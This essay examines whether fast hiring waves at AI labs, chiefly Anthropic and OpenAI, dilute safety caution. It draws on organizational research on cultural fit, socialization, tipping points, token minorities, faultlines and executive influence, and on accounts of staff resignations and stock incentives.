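A better approach is to measure how people behave at work. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues did this in *Enculturation Trajectories* (2018), using 10.24 million emails that 601 full-time employees of a mid-sized American technology firm sent one another over five years. They also had personnel records showing who had resigned and whom the firm had pushed out.

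They reasoned that people who fit in tend to write like their colleagues. A computer program sorted the words in each email into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words. These categories reflect style more than subject. If two employees discuss the same customer problem in the same technical terms but only one swears, the researchers would count that as a cultural mismatch. Swearing was the most important category at this firm.

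For each employee and each month, the researchers worked out how often every category appeared in the emails that person sent (O) and in those they received (I). They then compared the two sets of frequencies with M, the average of O and I:

JS(O, I) = ½ KL(O, M) + ½ KL(I, M)

cultural fit = −log JS(O, I)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one set of frequencies differs from another. JS is 0 when an employee writes exactly like the people who write to them and 1 when the two sets of writing have nothing in common. The minus sign in the second line means a smaller difference gives a higher fit.

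New employees started below the firm's average fit, rose quickly, and typically reached the average by the end of their first year. Their initial fit varied widely, even though the firm tried to hire people who would fit in. How fast they adapted mattered at least as much as where they began. Newcomers who fitted badly at first but adapted quickly were less likely to be dismissed than those who started well and then failed to adapt. An employee with low fit had an estimated 46 percent chance of having to leave within three years, four times the chance for an employee with median fit.

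The people who resigned at first adapted just like those who stayed. But their fit peaked about halfway through their time at the firm, and from then on they wrote less and less like their colleagues. Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as a loss of attachment to the firm.

Dismissing people who don't adapt protects the prevailing norms, whether cautious or careless. The people who resigned, by contrast, had once fitted in, so a company that loses many of them may be losing people who knew its earlier norms well. In a lab that has changed quickly, an early employee's fit could also fall because the lab's norms moved away from the employee's. The researchers checked for something like this by accounting for how much the firm's language changed from one period to the next, and the pattern held. That makes this explanation less likely for this firm, but a lab that triples in size might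 be different.

If a company doubles in size every year, half its staff have been there for less than a year, even if nobody leaves. If it triples, the share is two-thirds. Anthropic has grown fast enough that its median length of service is probably under a year, so newcomers there learn the job from many people who are still learning it themselves.

The email measure cannot detect this problem because it compares employees with whoever writes to them. A group of recruits from the same former employer could score high by writing to one another exactly as they did before. The scores also do not show whether newcomers adopted the habits of existing staff or existing staff adopted theirs.

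People can also write like their colleagues without agreeing with them. An engineer can learn a lab's slang in a month and still think its launch reviews are a waste of time. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some people put on a front, but argue that doing so is tiring and that people often stop by changing their views or leaving. Their results on departures come from a single firm, with 68 dismissals and 56 resignations. The study is good evidence that most people quickly adjust how they behave around new colleagues, but much weaker evidence that they adopt a company's deeper beliefs as quickly.

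### Why slow learners can be useful

Newcomers who adapt quickly help preserve a company's norms, but they also stop questioning them sooner. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) studies this trade-off with a simple simulation of 50 people, an outside world, and an "organizational code", which represents the beliefs built into a company's rules and customs. The world consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. For every fact, each person and the code hold a belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). People start with random beliefs, and the code starts with no opinions.

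In each round, the people and the code learn from each other. Wherever a person disagrees with the code and the code has an opinion, the person adopts the code's belief with probability p1, which represents the speed of socialization. The code, in turn, learns only from people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of this better-informed group disagrees with the code about a fact, the code keeps its old belief with probability

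(1 − p2)^k

Here p2 is how readily the code learns, and k is the number of better-informed people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If four of them disagree, one agrees and p2 is 0.5, then k is 3 and the code has a one in eight chance of keeping its belief.

Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, even though what they agree on may well be false. The code ended up containing the most knowledge when it learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt its beliefs. If people conform at once, they give up their correct but unusual beliefs before the code can copy them. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a group that all learned at the same moderate speed. Until everyone agreed, the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge and the fast learners gained most from it.

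March then added turnover, giving everyone some chance in each round of being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. When socialization was slow, turnover made the code worse, because people left before they had learned much. When socialization was fast, a moderate amount of turnover made the code better. Recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but most of what those people knew was already in the code, while recruits occasionally knew something that was not. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds several features of real organizations to the simulation, has a similar result, in which a low level of turnover helps and offsets some of the harm from fast socialization.

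Turnover mattered even more when March gave each fact about the world a 2 percent chance of flipping in every round. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while, but then everyone came to agree, nobody noticed that the facts had changed, and the code ended up no better than chance. When random recruits replaced 10 percent of the people in each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. AI changes quickly, so a lab whose staff all learned the same lessons about risk in 2021 might have the same trouble.

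The benefit depends on recruits who think differently from the organization. March notes that it would shrink considerably if the organization chose people who already agreed with its code. A lab that hires mainly from the AI safety community does roughly this. Hiring several hundred people from one technology company may also help less than it seems to, because they could differ from the lab but share many of the same beliefs.

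Companies may also push out the people who could teach them most. In the email study, employees who were slow to adapt were the most likely to lose their jobs, and in March's model slow learners supply most of the new knowledge. These are different kinds of slowness, since someone can write unusual emails without having useful ideas. Still, a newcomer who wants to keep a job has good reason to conform quickly, even if the company would learn more from someone who adapted slowly.

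The model is less reassuring about hiring waves than it first appears. Its organization never grows, and only moderate turnover helps it, whereas the invented lab took on two newcomers for every person it already had. In the model, the people who are right more often than the code can always be identified. No AI lab has that advantage, because it can't check who is right about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. It may instead copy the newcomers who release the most products or sound most sure of themselves. Some disputes about caution also aren't about facts, since two people can agree on the chance that an AI model will cause serious harm and still disagree about whether that chance is worth taking.

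## Rapid hiring around a founding group: Anthropic

Among the large American labs, Anthropic offers the best test of the idea that hiring waves dilute caution. Its founders and most of their first recruits agreed that AI was dangerous, and the company then grew from 85 people to more than 5,000 in less than four years. If dilution explains much, employees' views on caution should roughly match when they joined, with the longest-serving clearly more worried than the newest.

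### Anthropic at forty people

In *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak quotes Dario Amodei on wanting an organization focused "top to bottom" on one bet, which combined safety with the founders' shared belief that making models larger was a big part of the path to AGI. A recruit who mainly wanted to build powerful models was therefore not going against the founders' plan. Still, Nolan writes that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product.

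In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes joining this group in a junior role in the fall of 2022. About forty people shared a cramped office on two floors in San Francisco's Financial District, though the whole staff may have been larger, since The Information counted 85 at the start of 2023. The recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his stock to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done the same. He said yes, though he wasn't sure whether the job offer depended on his answer.

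One evening the company surprised its staff with a sushi chef. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that the meal set the wrong tone and that rice and beans would have been better, because they weren't there to get rich. In such a small company nearly everyone would have seen the message, so a newcomer could quickly learn how staff were supposed to feel about money.

Views of the danger already differed, though. Someone at lunch said they were all there because they worried about x-risk (existential risk, meaning human extinction or a catastrophe nearly as final). Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. The awkwardness suggests that worrying about extinction was the norm at Anthropic.

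Commercial pressure also came before the largest hiring waves. Vendrov had expected to help decide how to put AI to beneficial use, but by November 2022 he found that the company had mostly decided already, choosing uses such as automated customer support. The revenue from these would help it raise money to train bigger models and do more research. Recruits from big technology firms are unlikely to have introduced this reasoning, since it was already there when the staff fitted on two floors.

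Vendrov wrote this almost four years later, mostly from memory, and warns that the memoir favors emotionally intense moments, so the lunch conversation may not have gone exactly as he tells it. His account of the business plan is easier to believe, because Anthropic went on to sell mainly to other businesses.

### Who has arrived since

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months. He published the estimate on November 19, 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), he based it on the company's age and rapid growth, and Anthropic did not disclose a figure itself.

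A simple calculation supports the estimate. If a company grows steadily to G times its size in a year and nobody leaves, then

median length of service in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln G

A company that grows to two and a half times its size each year would have a median tenure of nine months. Anthropic tripled in the year before October 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of a study of the company's workforce. Tripling would give a median of about seven and a half months, so Kedrosky's figure may be a little high.

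Departures have probably changed the staff much less than arrivals have. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, reports, using figures for 2021 to 2023, that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI. It also reports that 8.2 people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. Some of the recruits from OpenAI, like Jan Leike, moved because they wanted more caution, so this group may have raised Anthropic's average caution.

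Anthropic's technical recruits have also become more experienced. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that juniors made up a shrinking share of technical hires. That share fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of the study. Teams that used Claude heavily found that it could do much of the routine coding and debugging that companies usually give to beginners, so the change seems to have little to do with values.

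Even so, the change could affect norms. Unlike a recent graduate, someone with ten years' experience has a former employer's launch process to fall back on. In the call centers that Dokko and colleagues studied, experienced recruits brought useful skills along with habits that slightly hurt their work. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. People expected to use their own judgment have more room to follow old habits. But the hiring figures cover seniority but not former employers, so a senior recruit may have spent those ten years raising user numbers at Meta or studying how AI systems could go wrong.

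The mix of jobs has also changed. Technical teams fell from 61 to 56 percent of the workforce, partly because the business side grew, according to *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the same study. If that share still held at the end of September, about 2,300 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees worked outside the technical teams, more than seven times the size of the whole company in late 2023. Many of them sell the product or handle its contracts and may never help decide whether a model is safe to release. The average caution of the whole staff could therefore fall without changing release decisions much.

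In the study's one direct complaint about pace, an employee described constant pressure at Anthropic to act as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. The remark is notable because the company published it, but it is one person's view and doesn't show whether the pressure comes from new colleagues, old ones or the founders.

### What early and late hires can earn

Kedrosky also said that earlier employees may hold stock from when the company was worth much less, while newer ones received theirs at far higher prices. He gave no figures, but public valuations give a rough idea of the difference. Fortune (2025) put Anthropic's value at $60 billion in February 2025. According to Nolan, the company ended its first day of trading in November 2026 at about $1.76 trillion, 29 times as much.

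Each share rose by less than that because the company issued new shares in the meantime. Still, by the end of that first day, an employee who had received stock in early 2025 had made a lot of money on paper, while one who received it at the offering price had gained little. If the share price then fell by half, the first employee would still be far ahead, but the second would have stock worth half of what they had expected.

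This gives recent recruits a reason to dislike long delays, since their stock will make them rich only if the company keeps growing. Early employees can more easily afford a fall in the price, but they usually have far more money at stake. A pledge like Vendrov's doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because someone who plans to give away a fortune, and believes it will do enormous good, may want the shares to rise as much as someone who plans to keep it. So the timing of stock awards could divide employees over delays, but it doesn't clearly make the early ones more cautious.

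### Amodei's doubts about newer employees

Dario Amodei has said that he spends a third or perhaps 40 percent of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good. To do this, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, Amodei speaks to the company every two weeks for about an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. He also answers employees' questions and posts his own thoughts on Slack. Recruits need a direct source like this for the founders' standards because so many of their colleagues are also new.

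In a February 2026 podcast interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, Amodei said the company had done extremely well at this and that employees trusted one another's motives. By August he seems to have been less sure. *Scoop*, an Axios report on Anthropic's job interviews (Mills, 2026), cites a source who said Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

That account comes from one unnamed person, but a change in Anthropic's interviews is consistent with it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Two former employees told Mills that the interviews had not always included this question. Posts on an anonymous forum suggest that Anthropic was asking it by 2025, so the worry may predate the August report.

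Former employees also told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to hold on to its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. They and Nolan's other sources describe a strain on that culture but don't say it has gone. They may also be comparing the company with an early period that they remember as more united than Vendrov's lunch suggests it was.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company has sought to create a "race to the top" on safety, in which AI companies compete to be careful, and that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center. A company can keep these aims and still find it harder to pass them on to thousands of new people. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the outside critic Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

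Anthropic's resistance to poaching is a point in its favor. When Meta tried to hire researchers from other labs, Anthropic refused to raise the pay of the employees Meta approached. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic lost only two people, both former Meta employees, while OpenAI lost dozens. But Meta's biggest recruiting drive was in the summer of 2025, before most of Anthropic's present staff had joined.

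Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under its October 2026 prospectus, employees other than the co-founders will receive a special class of stock that has no financial value but lets them vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust that elects most of the board. If that reading is right, the views of recent recruits could one day affect a formal vote, but only if those recruits sided with the founders.

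The filing also lists the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, among the risks to investors, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company's culture may depend on him as heavily as its business does, since a newcomer who stopped trusting him would have less reason to take his account of the mission seriously.

### Coxon's resignation

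Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In the post, whose opening Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. He also worried that people were underestimating what AI can do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

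He had been at Anthropic for four months, so he must have joined around May. According to Mills (2026), in a later *Scoop*, he left two months before he would have received any stock, though he still held some in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic stock makes his alarm more believable. It also makes him harder to reconcile with the dilution story, under which we would expect a recent recruit from OpenAI to be among the less cautious people at Anthropic.

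Coxon's account is weak evidence that Anthropic's norms declined, however, because he had never seen the company when it was small and told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

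Other researchers had resigned from AI labs with similar warnings. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) points out that this time, important people still at the company publicly supported the warning. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

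Hubinger came to Anthropic in 2023 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. He and Coxon agreed, though they joined about three years apart, when the company was very different in size. The exchange also suggests that senior staff could still express alarm openly. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether that alarm ever delays a model.

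### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh left at about the same time as Coxon but did not explain why until November. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he calls himself an early employee, although he joined in October 2024, when Anthropic was more than three years old and already had hundreds of staff. The description makes sense because the company grew so quickly that most of its staff when he left had joined after him. He began as a researcher training models to operate computers and later led a team that built internal research tools.

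Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He does not blame his newer colleagues. His complaint is that such people can talk themselves into compromises on safety. If they think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an unselfish reason to accept compromises that keep it ahead. He was disturbed by how much it seemed to take before the company would risk falling behind.

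He traces the change through the company's strategy, saying that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually, he says, people there came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. In *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, a Chinese summary of the letter, 杨 (2026) adds that Zarkesh cites the company's loosened commitment to pause as a sign of competitive pressure, but also credits Anthropic with important alignment research and real spending on safety.

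This is a serious problem for the dilution story. In the equations for a growing lab, recruits become more cautious as they learn a fixed standard from the founders. If Zarkesh is right, the standard changed. Perfect socialization would not have prevented that, because newcomers would have learned the latest version of the mission. Amodei's fortnightly talks could then spread the change as effectively as they preserve older standards.

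Zarkesh's account has weaknesses too. He was not there for the first part of the history he describes, so he must have learned about it from others. He also says his views hardened after he left, during hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. His letter reflects their opinions as well as what he saw inside Anthropic. But some of the company's change in strategy is on the public record, and the founders have remained in charge throughout.

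### Whether the split follows date of entry

Zarkesh and Coxon are only two people, but others who are known for their views on AI risk also joined late. Fortune reported that Holden Karnofsky joined in January 2025 to help craft safety strategy. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move that November from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, to help design Claude's character. In order of arrival, the people whose positions are public look like this:

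| Person | Joined | Position on caution |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders | 2021 | left OpenAI partly over safety; still lead Anthropic's strategy |
| Vendrov's teammate | by May 2023 | at Anthropic to build "cool things" |
| Evan Hubinger | 2023 | publicly agreed with Coxon while on the staff |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | left OpenAI after objecting to its priorities |
| Shaya Zarkesh | October 2024 | left partly because he doubted that Anthropic made the world better |
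| Holden Karnofsky | January 2025 | works on safety strategy |
| Joe Carlsmith | November 2025 | helps design Claude's character |
| Jacob Coxon | about May 2026 | resigned over the race to build more powerful AI |

Their positions don't match the order in which they joined. The least worried person on the list was one of the earliest to arrive, and the most alarmed was the last. The founders largely devised the strategy that Zarkesh and Coxon object to. At least in public, much of the argument at Anthropic is between people who all think AI could be catastrophic but disagree about whether building it first makes that less likely, not between careful early employees and careless newcomers.

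A list like this cannot show whether the average employee has become less cautious. Almost everyone on it is publicly known because of strong views about AI risk, whereas a salesperson who joined in 2026 and rarely thinks about extinction has no reason to write an open letter. Hiring thousands of people like that could have made the average employee considerably less cautious without causing a single public dispute.

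A fairer test would be to ask all staff anonymously which of a set of doubtful launches they would delay, and compare the answers by joining date, former employer and type of job. Anthropic could do this easily enough, since it surveyed employees in April 2026 about how they used Claude and already knows when each of them joined.

The next recruits may also differ from earlier ones. Some prominent figures in AI safety publicly broke with Anthropic in the months before its shares began trading. One critic, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, told Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." If people who share that opinion stop applying, Anthropic will have to fill more of its jobs with other people, who could be less worried about AI even if the interview questions stay the same.

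## When a minority of newcomers can change a norm

Some people affect their colleagues' behavior more than others do, so how careful a company is depends on more than its average attitude to caution. A minority of newcomers can set the norm for everyone if it is large enough that others find it easier to go along, united enough to keep its own habits, or powerful enough to decide what the rest must do.

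### The naming game

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on how large such a minority must be. It placed 194 people, recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members of a group met in random, anonymous pairs. Both partners saw a photograph of the same face and typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, then saw what the other had typed. Every group soon settled on one name.

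At that point a few players planted by the researchers all began typing a different name, and they kept typing it whatever their partners did. In five groups the planted players made up less than 25 percent of the group, and on average only 6 percent of the real participants were using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups the planted share was between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the real participants switched each time. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group. In one case, a single extra planted player made the difference between failure and success.

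It may seem odd that a quarter of the group can win when three-quarters still use the old name. Centola and colleagues explain it with a model in which people choose whichever name they have seen most often in their last 12 or so interactions. If a share c of a player's partners use the new name, the chance that more than half of the last 12 did so is

P = Σ (from k = 7 to 12) C(12, k) × c^k × (1 − c)^(12 − k)

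where C(12, k) is the number of ways to pick k partners out of 12. When c is 15 percent, P is about 1 in 1,500. When c is 25 percent, it is about 1 in 70. Players who happen to meet many planted players switch, which raises c for everyone else and makes the next switch more likely. With a smaller minority, the few who switch keep meeting people who use the old name, and they switch back.

The researchers stress that the 25 percent threshold can vary. In their simulations it rises to 40 percent if people remember their last 100 interactions. It also depends on which convention people like better. Suppose a player has seen the old name 60 percent of the time and the new one 40 percent, but a match on the new name pays twice as much. The expected payoff is 0.6 for the old name and 0.8 for the new one, so the player switches even though the old name is more common. When everyone prefers the new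 convention this strongly, a minority of less than 10 percent can be enough. If AI labs work at all like this, recruits who skip a tedious review may need fewer allies to change the norm than recruits who want to add one.

Estimates from other settings vary even more. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports published thresholds from 3.5 to 40 percent. According to *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), many observations suggest that a few dozen committed people can sometimes set off an abrupt change in a much larger population.

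### Why arguments about danger are different

In the naming game, neither name was better, and players earned money only by matching. But people in an AI lab who disagree about whether a model is dangerous are trying to be right. An engineer who fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has no reason to think it safer just because more colleagues call it safe.

But that engineer may stop mentioning the fear. Raising doubts in a launch meeting is more like the naming game than privately judging a risk is, because it depends a lot on what people expect others to do. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how quickly people might fall silent than to how quickly they might change their minds.

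Real newcomers also usually adapt, as they did in the email study, whereas the experiment's planted players never gave in. And people from one company don't necessarily want the same thing. Former Meta employees made up about a fifth of OpenAI's staff in 2025, which is close to the experiment's threshold, but that means little unless most of them were pushing for the same change.

Newcomers' share of a team may matter more than their share of the whole company, since people deal mainly with their teammates. Newcomers could make up 5 percent of a lab but half of the group that decides when to release its models.

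### Being one of a few

Unlike participants in the naming game, people in an office know who the newcomers are. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who studied a large American corporation in the 1970s, argued in 1977 that a minority's position depends on its share of the group. In a skewed group, the minority is about 15 percent or less. Kanter called its members tokens, because colleagues watch them closely and treat them as representatives of their kind. Tokens have little power and tend to conform. In a tilted group, where the minority is roughly 20 to 35 percent according to Psych Safety's *Men and Women of the Corporation*, its members can find allies and begin to affect the culture. In a balanced group, neither side controls the culture.

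Kanter wrote about women in a company run by men, but her argument was about rarity, so it could apply to other minorities. A lone recruit from a trading firm might become "the finance person", whom colleagues consult about money but ignore on safety. If a dozen others from the same firm were also on the recruit's team of forty, the recruit would have less reason to hide old habits.

Izraeli (1983), in *Sex Effects or Structural Effects?*, tested the theory on union committees in Israeli factories, comparing 18 committees that were at most 20 percent women with seven that were 41 to 60 percent women. On the committees with few women, women rated their own influence at 3.43 out of 5 and men rated theirs at 4.19. On the balanced committees, the difference was not significant. But men on both kinds of committee were equally likely to think that men had the skills for union work. A larger share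 seems to have changed how the minority saw itself but not the majority's opinion. This is uncertain, though, because women made up 75 percent of the workforce in the factories with balanced committees and only 38 percent in the others.

Numbers are also only one source of influence. Fairhurst and Snavely (1983), in *Majority and Token Minority Group Relationships*, argue that the position of tokens can vary when they have status or power from other sources. The women in these studies usually had less of both than the men around them. A famous researcher whom a lab spent months recruiting may be the only person there from a particular company, but is unlikely to be timid.

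Researchers also disagree about what happens as a minority grows. In *The effects of group proportions on group dynamics*, Tolbert, Andrews and Simons set out two opposing predictions. Relations may improve because members of the two groups get to know one another, or worsen because the majority begins to see the minority as competition.

### When differences line up

A minority that sticks together can keep its own norms without converting anyone. Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan proposed in 1998 that groups have faultlines, hypothetical lines that divide them into subgroups by their members' characteristics. A faultline is strong when several characteristics divide the group in the same place. In an AI lab, these characteristics might be former employer, job type and start date.

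Here are two invented teams of four:

| | Strong faultline | Weak faultline |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | social media firm, product, joined 2026 | social media firm, product, joined 2022 |
| Person 2 | social media firm, product, joined 2026 | social media firm, research, joined 2026 |
| Person 3 | safety nonprofit, research, joined 2022 | safety nonprofit, product, joined 2026 |
| Person 4 | safety nonprofit, research, joined 2022 | safety nonprofit, research, joined 2022 |

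Both teams have two people from each employer, two in each job and two from each year, so any count of their diversity would be the same. But on the first team, each person shares all three traits with one colleague and none with the other two, while on the second, every pair shares exactly one. A common way to measure a faultline is to divide the team into the two most distinct camps possible and calculate the share of the variation that lies between them. That share is 100 percent for the first team and one-third for the second.

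If the first team argues over whether to delay a launch, the argument probably also divides old staff from new and researchers from product managers. Giving way can then feel like letting down one's own side. On the second team, people who disagree about the launch still have something in common.

The two camps need not start with different views. *Why do faultlines matter?* (2007) describes a computer model in which people are drawn toward others who resemble them and reject those who don't. In the model, strong faultlines could damage the group even when members' opinions were initially unrelated to their backgrounds. So recruits from a social media firm might arrive with the same range of views on caution as everyone else and still end up on one side of the argument.

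Acquired teams are especially likely to create this problem because their members share a former employer and a start date. *Factional groups* discusses teams made up of representatives from two organizations, such as those that manage a merger, which have a faultline before their first meeting. It predicts that large differences between the factions will lead to arguments about the work, then personal hostility, and eventually a breakdown in cooperation.

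A strong faultline probably makes a tipping point harder to reach. Everyone in the naming game kept meeting everyone else, but a faction whose members talk mostly to one another has few chances to change other people's habits.

### Newcomers with authority

Centola and colleagues gave their minority no more power than anyone else, but some newcomers to AI labs arrive with a lot of power. In the invented lab of 1,000 people, staff would, on average, delay 80 of 100 doubtful launches. Suppose the lab hires a head of product who would delay only 40, and lets that person decide. The lab now delays half as many launches, although nobody has changed their mind and the staff average still rounds to 80.

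People with authority mostly influence caution indirectly. An executive who judges teams by weekly users gives engineers a reason to release early, even if the executive never mentions safety. Cutting the testing budget leaves fewer chances to find a problem. If the company promotes people who release quickly, employees who would privately prefer to wait may hurry because they want the next promotion. The same powers can make a lab more careful, for instance if a new executive gives the safety team a veto and rewards people who use it.

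It is harder to show that executives bring particular policies from their last employer. The best-known evidence is from Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, who followed about 500 top managers, each of whom had worked for at least three years at each of two or more large American companies. For each policy, such as research spending or the number of acquisitions, they estimated

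y = year + firm + finances + CEO + CFO + other executives + error

Here y is the firm's policy in a given year. The first three terms account for the economy that year, the firm's usual behavior and its current financial position. The next three show whether policy differed while a particular manager was there. The managers had to have changed firms, because otherwise their habits couldn't be distinguished from the company's.

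Adding individual managers to the model increased the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average. For acquisitions the share rose from 25 to 36 percent, and heads of divisions and chief operating officers accounted for much of the increase. A newcomer may therefore be able to affect a company's policies without running the whole company. When a manager's first firm had spent more on research than the model predicted, the manager's second firm tended to do so too, by about 65 percent as much. This pattern hardly appeared in the three years before the manager arrived.

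Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that companies don't choose executives at random. A board that has decided to buy competitors may hire someone who has done it before, and the new executive then carries out the board's plan. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) tried to avoid this problem by studying chief executives who left for reasons outside the board's control. In an earlier version of the work, which Small (2011) introduced in *Managers Who Lack Style*, they used deaths, health problems and some ordinary retirements in a set of 8,615 firms. They found no significant sign of unusual changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability after these departures.

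Unusually large changes did follow other departures, especially when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this to mean that new chief executives can change a company, but in ways the board expects when it hires them. They also conclude that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to the next.

The statistical analysis may also be flawed. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated it in *Revisiting managerial “style”* and generally found weaker effects. They then randomly assigned managers to firms where they had never worked, and these invented careers gave results about as strong as the real ones. One likely reason is that company policies drift over time, so almost any stretch of years looks a little unusual whoever is in charge.

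Some later evidence points the other way. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, found that individual managers help explain how exposed companies are to swings in the whole market. But they also tracked managers from firm to firm, so the same doubts may apply to their work, and exposure to the stock market has little to do with whether an AI model is safe.

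A lab's leaders can change how people work by changing targets. The research gives much less reason to blame a new executive's previous employer for those targets. If a lab hires someone from an advertising business and then starts trying to gain more users, the founders may have decided to pursue growth before they began interviewing.

### What each mechanism would look like inside a lab

Someone with access to a lab's launch records and anonymous surveys of its staff could look for different signs of each mechanism:

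| Mechanism | What one should see | If the newcomers later leave |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping point | little change at first, then long-serving staff switch quickly, starting in teams with many newcomers | the new habit survives, because everyone now expects it |
| Position of a small minority | isolated newcomers conform, then speak up more as others like them join | those who remain become quieter |
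| Faultline | the same people take the same sides in unrelated disputes | the camps weaken, but the original staff keep their views |
| Authority | behavior changes soon after a new appointment or target, mainly under that executive, while private opinions stay the same | behavior can change back if a successor drops the target |

Even these signs could have other explanations. Product managers and safety researchers may disagree about every launch because their jobs expose them to different problems, whatever companies they came from. A researcher looking for a faultline based on former employers would have to compare people who do the same job. When a change comes soon after an executive arrives, the lab may have hired that executive to make it.

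Outsiders usually have neither the records nor the surveys. They can see appointments and reorganizations, which companies announce, but not when people in a launch meeting stop objecting. Public evidence therefore probably makes authority look more important than it is relative to the other mechanisms.

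## Newcomers in senior posts: OpenAI and its recruits from Meta

OpenAI had rival camps long before it hired executives from Meta. Karen Hao, a journalist who first reported from inside the company in 2019, describes three in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). According to a summary on the blog Intelligibberish (2026), the exploratory research group wanted to extend what AI could do, the safety group wanted to prevent catastrophes, and the startup group wanted to sell products as fast as possible.

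The startup group was already ambitious before the recruits from Meta arrived. Altman had run Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches startups, and Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, which gave it customers to serve. Soon afterward the safety group lost the people who went on to found Anthropic. So the startup group had already gained influence relative to the safety group before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

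Hiring then moved OpenAI further in that direction. Goldman writes in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024) that hundreds of people joined after ChatGPT, often from product, sales and marketing jobs, while earlier employees had come from AI research or safety circles. This contrast is a little too simple, since anyone who joined in 2021 or 2022 came to a company that was already selling its models. But OpenAI was slow to hire people to deal with its new users. According to the same summary of Hao's reporting, barely a dozen employees worked on trust and safety, the job of stopping people from abusing a product, when ChatGPT became popular.

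### The letter for Altman's return

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless he came back, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Several of the directors worried a good deal about AI risk, so the letter could be read as newer, more commercial employees outvoting the cautious ones.

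The numbers don't fit that reading. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, so slightly more than half of the staff in November had been there for nine months or less. But only about 45 people did not sign. Even if all 45 had been there since February, 330 of the 375 earlier employees signed, or 88 percent. If a fifth of the 375 had left by November, the share would still be 85 percent. Some of the employees most worried about safety also sided with the staff, including Jan Leike, who said publicly that the board should resign and who left over safety six months later.

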